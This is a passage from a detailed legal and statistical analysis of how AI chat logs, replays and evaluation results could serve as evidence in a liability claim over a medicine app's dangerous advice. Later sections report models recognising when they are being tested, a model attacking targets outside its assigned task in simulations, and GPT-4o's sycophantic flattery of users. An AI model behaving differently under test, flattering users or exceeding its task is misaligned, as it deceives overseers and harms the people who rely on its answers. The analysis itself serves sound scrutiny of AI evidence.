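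| Sampling settings, which control how often the software picks a less likely token, and the seed that starts its random choices | Can an expert rerun the conversation under the same conditions? |
| Retrieved documents, which the app looked up and added to the model's input | Did the dose come from an outdated leaflet? |
| Memory, meaning facts the app saved from earlier conversations | Had the app stored the user's age and kidney trouble? |
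| Tool calls, meaning requests to other programs and the replies | Did a dose calculator return the wrong number? |
| Filter decisions, with scores and the action taken | Did a filter catch the answer and fail to block it? |

The conversation on the screen may also differ from what the model received. Models accept a limited amount of text, so many apps drop or summarise the oldest messages in long conversations. By the 64th exchange, the app may have cut the message in which the user listed their other medicines. The developer therefore needs to keep both the transcript and the exact input to the model.

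Responsibility for these records is often split. If the app runs on another company's model, the app's maker can log what it sent and received, but only the supplier can say which weights produced the response. Suppliers often offer a general model name that always points to their newest version. An app maker that logs only this name may be unable to identify the model a year later.

Frank Ramos, an American defence lawyer writing for CLM, an association for insurance claims and litigation professionals, advises manufacturers to log every decision, the inputs behind it and the system's confidence in it. A language model's closest equivalent to confidence is the probability of each token it chose. These probabilities are easy to record and could later show whether the word "double" was a likely choice or an unlikely one at that point in the sentence. They need careful interpretation, though,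 because a model can word the same bad advice in hundreds of ways, each improbable.

### Retention duties and deletion rights

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, provide otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers. Providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years.

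None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The EU published the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The medicine app would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment, and the later date would then apply. A system on the market by that date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, so an app released in March 2027 might never have to meet them.

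A developer that complied with the AI Act's logging rules could still lack the evidence it needs. Under the Product Liability Directive, injured people generally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A developer that deletes logs after the six-month minimum could have none left when the claim arrives. Article 12 also doesn't specify in detail what most systems must log, so a log might satisfy the Act and still omit the hidden instructions.

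The General Data Protection Regulation, however, forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it and gives people a right to have it erased. Conversations about heart medicine are health data, which the regulation protects more strictly. The regulation makes an exception for data needed to bring or defend a legal claim, but a developer would struggle to use it to justify keeping every user's conversations for years in case one of them sues.

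The two duties conflicted in a copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI in New York. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep preserving new conversations ended that September.

A developer can avoid much of the conflict by treating version records and conversation logs separately. Model weights, hidden instructions, filter settings and release dates are not records about individual users, so privacy law is rarely a reason to discard them, and the developer can keep them for as long as anyone might sue. It can delete conversations on a short schedule and suspend deletion for a particular user as soon as it receives a complaint or a report of injury. But if the app deletes conversations after 30 days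 and the user spends two months recovering before complaining, the developer's copy will be gone.

### Running the model again

An expert can attempt a replay by running the same model again on the recorded input. If the disputed answer came in the 64th exchange of a conversation, the expert should supply the first 63 exchanges exactly as logged, along with the user's 64th message, and have the model generate only the final answer. If the model also regenerated its earlier answers, the user's recorded replies would soon stop making sense.

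The replay may still produce a different answer. The most obvious cause is sampling: most chat apps pick tokens partly at random to make the text less repetitive. An expert can turn this off by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. That would make the runs more alike, but it would no longer test the app as the user encountered it.

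Even at temperature zero, a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

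The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to a one followed by 20 zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was rounded away. If it subtracts the large number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model's calculations include a huge number of such additions.

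Thinking Machines traced the variation mainly to how busy the server is, whereas many engineers had blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. The server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which it adds numbers. This changes the results only slightly, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, that can be enough to change which one ranks first, and then all the text that follows may change. The user's answer may therefore have depended partly on how many other people were using the service at that moment, which hardly any incident log would record.

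The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, this change slowed the generation of 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running models, have since added modes that remove this effect of batch size.

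If the medicine app had run that way and logged its seed, a single replay on the same hardware and software should reproduce the answer word for word. A mismatch would strongly suggest that part of the record was wrong or missing. Few developers will want to slow down a service with millions of users to prepare for a possible lawsuit, but a developer that sells medical advice might reasonably do so.

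An expert trying to reproduce the output may face other obstacles. The supplier may have retired the model, and an outsider cannot run it if only the supplier holds the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this does not give a claimant's expert access to them. The tools the model used may also have changed. A drug database that returned a wrong leaflet in June may return a corrected one today, so the expert should give the model the recorded reply instead of querying the database again. Different processors or software versions can also alter the results.

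If an app samples its answers at random, one replay proves very little, so the experts need many. Suppose the dangerous answer appears in 1% of replays. The chance that 100 independent replays all miss it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An expert would need 299 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. If the true rate were 0.1%, 100 replays would all miss it 90% of the time.

A developer that replays the conversation 100 times without getting the dangerous answer has shown little. When the dispute is over whether the user forged the transcript, 100 clean replays are certain if the app never gives that answer and 37% likely if it gives it in 1% of runs. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7 in the developer's favour, which a server log matching the user's transcript would easily outweigh. If nobody disputes the transcript, the replays only help estimate how often the app would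 go wrong at that point in the conversation, and even an app that fails 3% of the time would produce 100 clean runs about one time in 20. It is not obvious that the public has to accept a 3% chance of being told to take a dangerous dose.

The developer could also easily bias a replay by stopping after a batch of runs with no failures, using the current filters instead of those in place at the time of the incident, or leaving out the stored memory. The result is much stronger evidence if both sides' experts agreed beforehand on the number of runs and the settings, and kept every output.

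### What a complete log can and cannot prove

A complete log can prove what the user wrote, what the app answered, which version produced the answer and which safeguards ran. These facts alone can decide some disputes. If the log shows that the dose came from a tool that returned a wrong figure, or that the user had pasted in someone else's prescription, the argument about the model becomes largely irrelevant.

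A log does not explain why the model produced its output, and the developer's other records may not either. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem through hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, assumed a cooperative defendant that hands over its documentation, training data and logs. They concluded that an expert could still have considerable difficulty proving a fault or a defect, because the systems are opaque and unpredictable and learn correlations instead of causes. The cases predate today's chat assistants, but the difficulty applies to a language model at least as much.

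A log of one conversation cannot show that the app was safe, because safety depends on how the app behaves across all the conversations people can be expected to have with it. A developer will therefore rarely defeat a presumption of defect with logs alone. Logs are more useful for contesting the claimant's account of the incident or identifying a cause outside the app.

Missing logs can expose a developer to more than a presumption of defect for failing to disclose evidence. Ramos warns that American claimants have begun to argue that an unexplainable system is itself defectively designed, and that a safer design could have logged the factors behind each decision. CLM's readers are mostly on the defence side, so the warning is not advocacy for claimants. Courts have not yet settled the point.

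### Lost data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

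Minutes after the crash, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy. When the victims' side asked for the data, Tesla said it did not have it. A hacker working for the victims' lawyers later recovered the deleted files from the car's Autopilot computer, along with signs that the car had uploaded them. At trial, the lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing key evidence. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

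The jury's verdict on 1 August 2025 was the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot, according to *Benavides v. Tesla* by the defence law firm WSHB. Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). They awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it.

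The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit as pending. The Chamber filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed one that month, asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages.

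The verdict does not establish whether Tesla concealed the data or lost track of it, or how much that dispute affected the jurors. But the victims' lawyers benefited from a second copy that survived on a chip in the wrecked car. If the medicine app's developer mislaid its server logs, the user would have no complete copy, because the user's phone might hold the visible messages but not the hidden instructions or the filter scores.

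Courts treat careless loss and deliberate destruction of evidence differently. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic data for a lawsuit and nothing can replace it, a judge may order measures to cure the harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume the data was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. Section 444 of the German Code of Civil Procedure similarly lets a court accept one party's account of a document the other party destroyed to keep it out of the case. Routine deletion before anyone had complained would usually fall outside both rules. A developer can therefore protect itself by following a written deletion schedule, though a claimant should check when the developer adopted the schedule.

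### Hash chains, timestamps and certified copies

The developer keeps its own logs, so it could alter them. It could change an embarrassing entry, keep only the logs of conversations that went well, or configure the logging program to leave out filter scores. Changing the visible messages would risk exposure, because the user has a copy. But only the developer has the hidden instructions and the filter decisions, so a court should trust records of those much less if they aren't protected against tampering. Users can alter evidence too, since anyone with a web browser can change the words on a page before taking a screenshot.

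A developer can make later changes to a file detectable by using a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and with modern hashing methods, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

1. When the app gives its 64th answer, the logging program writes an entry and calculates the entry's hash.
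2. The program includes that hash in the next entry before hashing that one in turn, so each entry depends on all the earlier ones. This is a hash chain.
3. Every hour, the developer sends the newest hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The service never sees the conversation.
4. After the complaint, a forensic examiner copies the log, checks that the copy and the original have the same hash, and signs a certificate describing the process.
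5. The claimant's expert recalculates the whole chain from the copy and compares it with the signed timestamps.

Suppose an employee changes "double the dose" to "ask about the dose" a week after the incident. The altered entry's hash no longer matches the one recorded in the following entry. The employee could recalculate every later entry to make the chain look intact, but the new hashes would not match those that the outside service had signed the week before. Without the outside service, a developer who controlled the entire chain could rebuild it undetected.

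The law gives some of these steps extra weight. In the EU, courts presume that a qualified electronic timestamp, issued by an officially supervised service, shows the correct date and time and that the data has not changed since. Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party authenticate a copy of electronic data with a qualified person's certificate, typically based on matching hashes, instead of witness testimony.

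All this proves that the record has not changed since the timestamp, but not that it was accurate or complete to begin with. If the logging program never recorded filter decisions, the chain will still pass verification without them. An employee who alters an entry before the hourly timestamp may also escape detection, and a developer could keep two chains and produce only the more favorable one.

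Records that the developer does not control can reveal gaps in its logs. If the app runs on another company's model, the supplier's bills should show how many requests the app sent on the day of the incident, and a log with fewer entries needs an explanation. The developer could also send users a hash of each answer they receive as a receipt, which would make it hard to deny later that the answer existed. Logs deserve more weight when the developer set up such checks before any dispute, because it gave up much of its ability to shape the evidence.

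Hash chains can also be compatible with the right to erasure. If the chain contains only the hashes of conversations, the developer can delete the text and leave the chain intact. However, a hash may count as personal data while someone can still link it to a person.

### The Post Office cases and English law

The worst known failure of computer records as evidence involved Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for British post offices. Horizon reported shortfalls at branches, and the Post Office prosecuted many of the subpostmasters who ran them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the system, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). There had been 90 such convictions in the preceding 11 years. Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by statute on 24 May 2024.

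Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer records out of criminal trials unless the party relying on them showed that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had complained that prosecutions might fail on these technical requirements. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and after the repeal courts presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to find that evidence without access to the system.

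The subpostmasters had no such access. In a 2019 civil case, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. An unaltered printout would have shown only what the system contained at the time of printing.

The presumption that computer evidence is reliable still stands. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved a clause in the House of Lords that would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit disputed computer evidence only if reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the clause after the government indicated that it would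 act through court rules instead. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, accepted that this might be right but complained that it left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) also mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The concern is reasonable, since trials routinely involve phone records and card payments that nobody disputes. Arbuthnot had already argued, citing a letter from the minister, that France, Germany and India are all stricter and that their criminal courts still function.

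These changes concern criminal trials, while a claim over the medicine app would be civil. Arbuthnot asked the government to address the civil rules too. Under section 9 of the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a company can already put its business records in evidence with a certificate signed by one of its own officers, though the judge decides how much weight they deserve. A judge who presumed that the app's computers had worked properly would come close to assuming the answer to the main question in the case. Treating the logging program and the model separately would be more sensible, because a reliable program can accurately record a model's bad advice.

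Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how anyone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system. Parallel Parliament's record also includes Lord Beamish's account of Capture, the faulty software that some Post Office branches used before Horizon. The system was gone and the Post Office had said it held no information about it, so campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. A claimant in the medicine case should therefore ask early for the logging program's fault reports, the list of staff who could edit the log entries, and a working copy of the model before the developer retires it.

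## Showing how often the system fails, from evaluation results

The developer will rely mainly on evaluations, planned tests that it scores and records, to show how the medicine app behaves beyond the one disputed conversation. It will offer its 3,000 test conversations without a failure as proof that the app fails no more often than the public has to accept.

### What an evaluation log contains

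Many developers run such tests with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Inspect's *Log Files*, the program stores the data from each evaluation in a structured file. The main fields include the task, the model, the creation time, the dataset, the settings, the individual test items and the overall scores, according to a guide on SkillsMP.

A good log for the medicine app would let an expert read every test message and reply, see each conversation's score and the rule or program that produced it, and check which version of the app the developer tested and when. The replies matter more than the total score because the claimant's cardiologist can use them to score the conversations again, and may disagree with the original scores. A developer that produces only a summary table is withholding the records an opponent would need to check the results.

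Inspect also records whether a run succeeded, failed with an error or ended early. A log marked "cancelled" needs an explanation, because someone may have stopped the run after seeing bad results. Inspect includes a function for writing log files, so a file in the right format does not prove that the test took place. The hash chains and outside timestamps that protect incident logs can help protect evaluation logs too.

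### Whether a low failure rate answers a claim about one answer

Even if the developer proves that the app gives dangerous advice in only one medicine conversation in a million, the user could reply that it did so in theirs.

Product law offers some support for that reply. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a mineral water company could be liable for a bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack, even if no inspection could have found it. The company could be liable even though nearly all its other bottles were sound.

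The developer would answer that nothing went wrong with this user's copy of the app because, unlike bottles in a batch, every copy runs the same weights. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains the American distinction behind this argument. A manufacturing defect arises when something goes wrong in making a particular item, while a design defect affects every item sold. On this argument, the complaint must be about the design, and the safety of a design depends partly on how often it causes harm.

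The claimant could respond that the app picks its words partly at random, so its answers vary in quality much as bottles do. The directive has a single definition of defect and does not require a court to choose between the two categories. But the developer probably has the better argument, because the Court of Justice's 2015 pacemaker judgment also relied on the risk of failure across a whole group of products. If a court can find a product that has not failed defective because its group has a high failure rate, it should also give some weight to a low failure rate when a product has failed.

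The directive does not specify what failure rate is low enough. The law protects what users are entitled to expect, so a developer can argue that its system's failure rate is acceptable. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) observes that people already use language models without understanding that the models make things up in ways a human collaborator would not. If the law protected whatever users happened to believe, even very rare failures might be too many.

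One possible benchmark is a human professional. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites research in which counselling chatbots gave unsafe responses in roughly 20% of crisis scenarios, compared with 7% for human therapists. A developer with better figures would still have to show that the people and the software faced the same questions with the same information. A pharmacist, for example, can look at the prescription, which the software may not be able to do. Matching a pharmacist's error rate would not settle liability, because an injured patient usually has to prove that a professional was careless, whereas a manufacturer is liable without fault.

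Developers more often compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitoring program flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of them for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar result for the medicine app would show that it was safer than the last version, but not that it was safe enough. If the new version did worse, the comparison would help the claimant by showing that a safer design was feasible.

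A measured failure rate can also become evidence against the developer. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts weigh the probability and size of a loss against the cost of precautions when they decide whether someone was careless, and that internal risk assessments can supply the first two figures. If the developer measured a rate of 0.1% and released the app anyway, its own files would show that it could expect 2,000 dangerous answers a month.

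### What zero failures can rule out

Let *p* be the chance that the app gives a dangerous answer in a randomly chosen conversation. The chance that one test is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent tests are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which such a clean result would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

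*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This calculation, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit of 0.1% for 3,000 clean tests. With 2 million medicine conversations a month, the test results are compatible with up to 2,000 dangerous answers. To lower the limit to one in a million, or two dangerous answers a month, the developer would need about 3 million clean tests.

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to distinguish a very safe app from a much less safe one. If the app failed once in a million conversations, it would pass all 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time. If it failed once in 10,000, or 200 times a month, it would still pass them all 74% of the time. A clean result is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower failure rate as at the higher one.

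One failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.10%, with no failures, to about 0.16%. Hiding that failure would hardly improve the developer's statistics, and could ruin its credibility if discovered.

The calculation is also valid only if the developer drew its tests at random from the conversations people have with the system. Three thousand variations on 50 questions amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. And if every test was short, the rule of three gives no upper limit on the failure rate at the 64th exchange of a long conversation.

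Suppose 2% of conversations about medicine, or 40,000 a month, run past 50 exchanges. The developer's tests included no conversations that long, and a random sample of 3,000 would include only about 60. If none of those 60 produced a dangerous answer, the upper limit on the failure rate in long conversations would be about 5%, which would again allow 2,000 dangerous answers a month.

The failure rate also depends on whether the developer counts answers or conversations. If each answer had an independent 0.1% chance of being dangerous, a conversation of 64 answers would have a 6.2% chance of containing at least one dangerous answer. For its simulated long conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of individual messages that were safe. That measure is reasonable, but a reader who mistook it for the share of safe conversations would greatly underestimate the risk.

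### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Few developers can write and score 3 million realistic conversations, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from fewer tests.

One approach is to ask the same question many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The medicine app may therefore still have a small risk of failing a question that it passed once.

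The researchers used importance sampling to reduce the number of answers they needed. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then gave each harmful answer less weight according to how much more likely the adjustment had made it. Suppose the adjusted model gives 100 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and each was 1,000 times more likely than in the original model. The estimated rate for the original is 100 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or 0.02%. In the experiments, this approach matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

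Estimating the probability of a harmful answer this way requires access to the model's internals, which a claimant's expert may not have. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for "Can I double my tablets?" may therefore be a poor guide to "Would two be OK tonight?"

Another method estimates how risky the worst questions will be when many more people use the system. Jones, Tong and colleagues measured the chance of a bad answer to each test question in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They took the ten riskiest questions, fitted a line relating risk to how rare such questions were, and extended it to a larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

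That is impressive for a forecast but rather imprecise for a court, because a factor of ten could be the difference between 200 and 2,000 dangerous answers a month. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as the real ones, which the claimant disputes.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that concentrating on the few inputs that cause most failures reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. The same reduction would cut 3 million tests to about 19,000. But the experiments used templates for school mathematics problems, and dangerous medical answers may not be concentrated in so few inputs.

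Some methods do not estimate real-world rates. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of extreme behaviour, such as very long answers, with as few as 200 queries. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution built from random numbers, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. An expert could use the results to compare two models, but not to say how many patients received bad advice.

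OpenAI has come closest to producing the evidence a court would want. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, stopped each at a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. They then counted the bad answers to forecast how often the new model would give them after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the figures from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

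The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. It attributes most of its large errors to differences between the test setup and the live product. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, though they did better where rates had changed substantially.

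This method suits the medicine case because it can directly test answers given late in a conversation. The developer could take real conversations with 63 completed exchanges and have the app answer the next message thousands of times. However, the developer would need conversations from earlier users, and the method is still unreliable for detecting very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

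### How a developer could get a clean result from an unsafe app

When test results vary at random, a developer can easily get a better result by running the test again. Suppose the app's true failure rate is 0.1%. A run of 1,000 tests will show no failures about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). If the developer does ten such runs, the chance that at least one shows no failures is about 99% (1 − 0.63^10). The developer can then report only that run without falsifying any results.

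The table compares this app with one that fails only once in a million conversations.

| What the developer reports | Chance if the rate is one in a million | Chance if the rate is one in 1,000 | Likelihood ratio in favour of the safer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only run of 1,000 tests, which was clean | 99.9% | 37% | 2.7 |
| One clean run chosen from ten | almost 100% | 99% | 1.01 |
| All ten runs, every one clean | 99% | 0.0045% | about 22,000 |

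The first two reports could look identical, but the second proves almost nothing. A claimant should therefore ask for a list of every run, including cancelled ones, and compare it with bills for computing time.

Evaluation results can change from one run to the next without any dishonesty. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict from 20 runs on only 92.5% of prompts. A developer that reruns a test because the first result looked odd may sincerely believe the second result.

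The developer can influence the measured failure rate even more by choosing the questions, for example by leaving out long conversations, confused users or patients who take several medicines. Claimants can overstate the failure rate by quoting results from tests that the developer deliberately made hard. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

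The scorer, often another language model, can make mistakes too. If it misses half of all dangerous answers, 3,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 1,500 with a perfect scorer, and the upper limit doubles to 0.2%, or 4,000 dangerous answers a month. Which system looks more reliable also depends partly on what the tester counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared a strict definition that counted only harmful answers with broader ones that added failures to refuse and then gibberish. The model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time.

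Setup errors can affect even a large company's evaluation results. OpenAI published health scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised them on 22 September because it had misconfigured the tests. A developer might not notice a similar error in its own tests until the claimant's expert found it.

A model's training data may also include the test questions, or close copies of them, in which case its score partly reflects memorization. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of hacking ability, OpenAI built a new test from recently disclosed software flaws because it was concerned about this kind of contamination. The medicine app's developer could create the same problem by correcting the app's wrong answers and then retesting it on the same questions. Correcting them is sensible, but only new questions can show whether the app has improved more generally.

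Finally, the tested system may differ from the one the user had. OpenAI runs many safety tests without the finished product's additional safeguards, which may make the product look less safe than it is. A product could also look safer than it is if the developer tested it with a strict filter and later loosened the filter to reduce complaints.

### When a system can tell that it is being tested

A product can pass an official test that does not reflect its ordinary behaviour, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped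 expose the difference by measuring exhaust as the cars were driven.

Volkswagen intended its cars to behave differently in emissions tests, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. A language model may behave differently in tests even if nobody intended it to. The developer's lack of intent would matter in a criminal case, but it would not make the test results any more representative of normal use.

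Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score was how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored higher than its predecessors.

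The measurements depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that using questions chosen for a different model could lower a score by up to 0.08. Asking a model directly whether it is being tested measures only whether it can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would notice unprompted or act differently if it did.

A model can recognise tests almost perfectly when they look artificial. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. Exam-style questions and similar cues made many of the tests recognisable. Williams and colleagues also ran simulations based on real conversations, which GPT-5.2 labelled as evaluations at rates much closer to the rate for real use.

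Models sometimes mention the test unprompted in their written reasoning. According to OpenAI, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found this in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

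Anthropic also reports that its Sonnet 5 model expressed awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it withheld full results from one group of tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised them as tests, and it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

This could seriously weaken the medicine app's evidence. In the worst case, the app would recognise 99% of the tests and always behave safely when it did. Only 30 of the 3,000 tests would then measure its ordinary behaviour, and the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 10%. These studies do not show that models give safer medical advice when they recognise a test, so a claimant should not present the worst case as a finding.

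Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated cyberattacks on targets outside its assigned task, while often considering that the environment might be fake. The institute noted that the tests would be much weaker evidence of what the model would do to real targets if it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation. Experts for both sides should therefore compare its behaviour in recognised and unrecognised tests, bearing in mind that a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

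### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

A product can also pass its tests because nobody tested for the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

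OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company missed sycophancy in a model update. Its standard test results generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the positive results.

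The company completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but caused the problem in combination. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

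If someone had sued over advice from that version, the passed tests, though genuine, would have been almost irrelevant. The testers' doubts would probably have hurt OpenAI's defence more than the passed tests helped it, because they showed that people inside the company had noticed something the scores didn't show. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releasing a model and treat it as a reason to block the release. A developer preparing a defence should look for informal warnings in its own files before it relies on the official results.

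### What makes test results more convincing

A developer can remove much of its own influence over the results by settling the test plan before the first run. The plan should state the questions, the number of runs, the exact version of the system, the scoring rule and when testing will stop. An outside timestamp can prove that the plan came first. If the developer later changes the plan for a good reason, it should keep both plans and explain the change.

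It should also keep all the replies from every run. In the medicine case, ten complete runs with one failure among 10,000 tests would give an upper limit of about 0.05%, half the limit from 3,000 clean tests. They would also be far more believable than one perfect run out of an unknown number of runs. Doctors who do not know which version they are reading should check a random sample of the scores, including those for answers that the scoring program passed.

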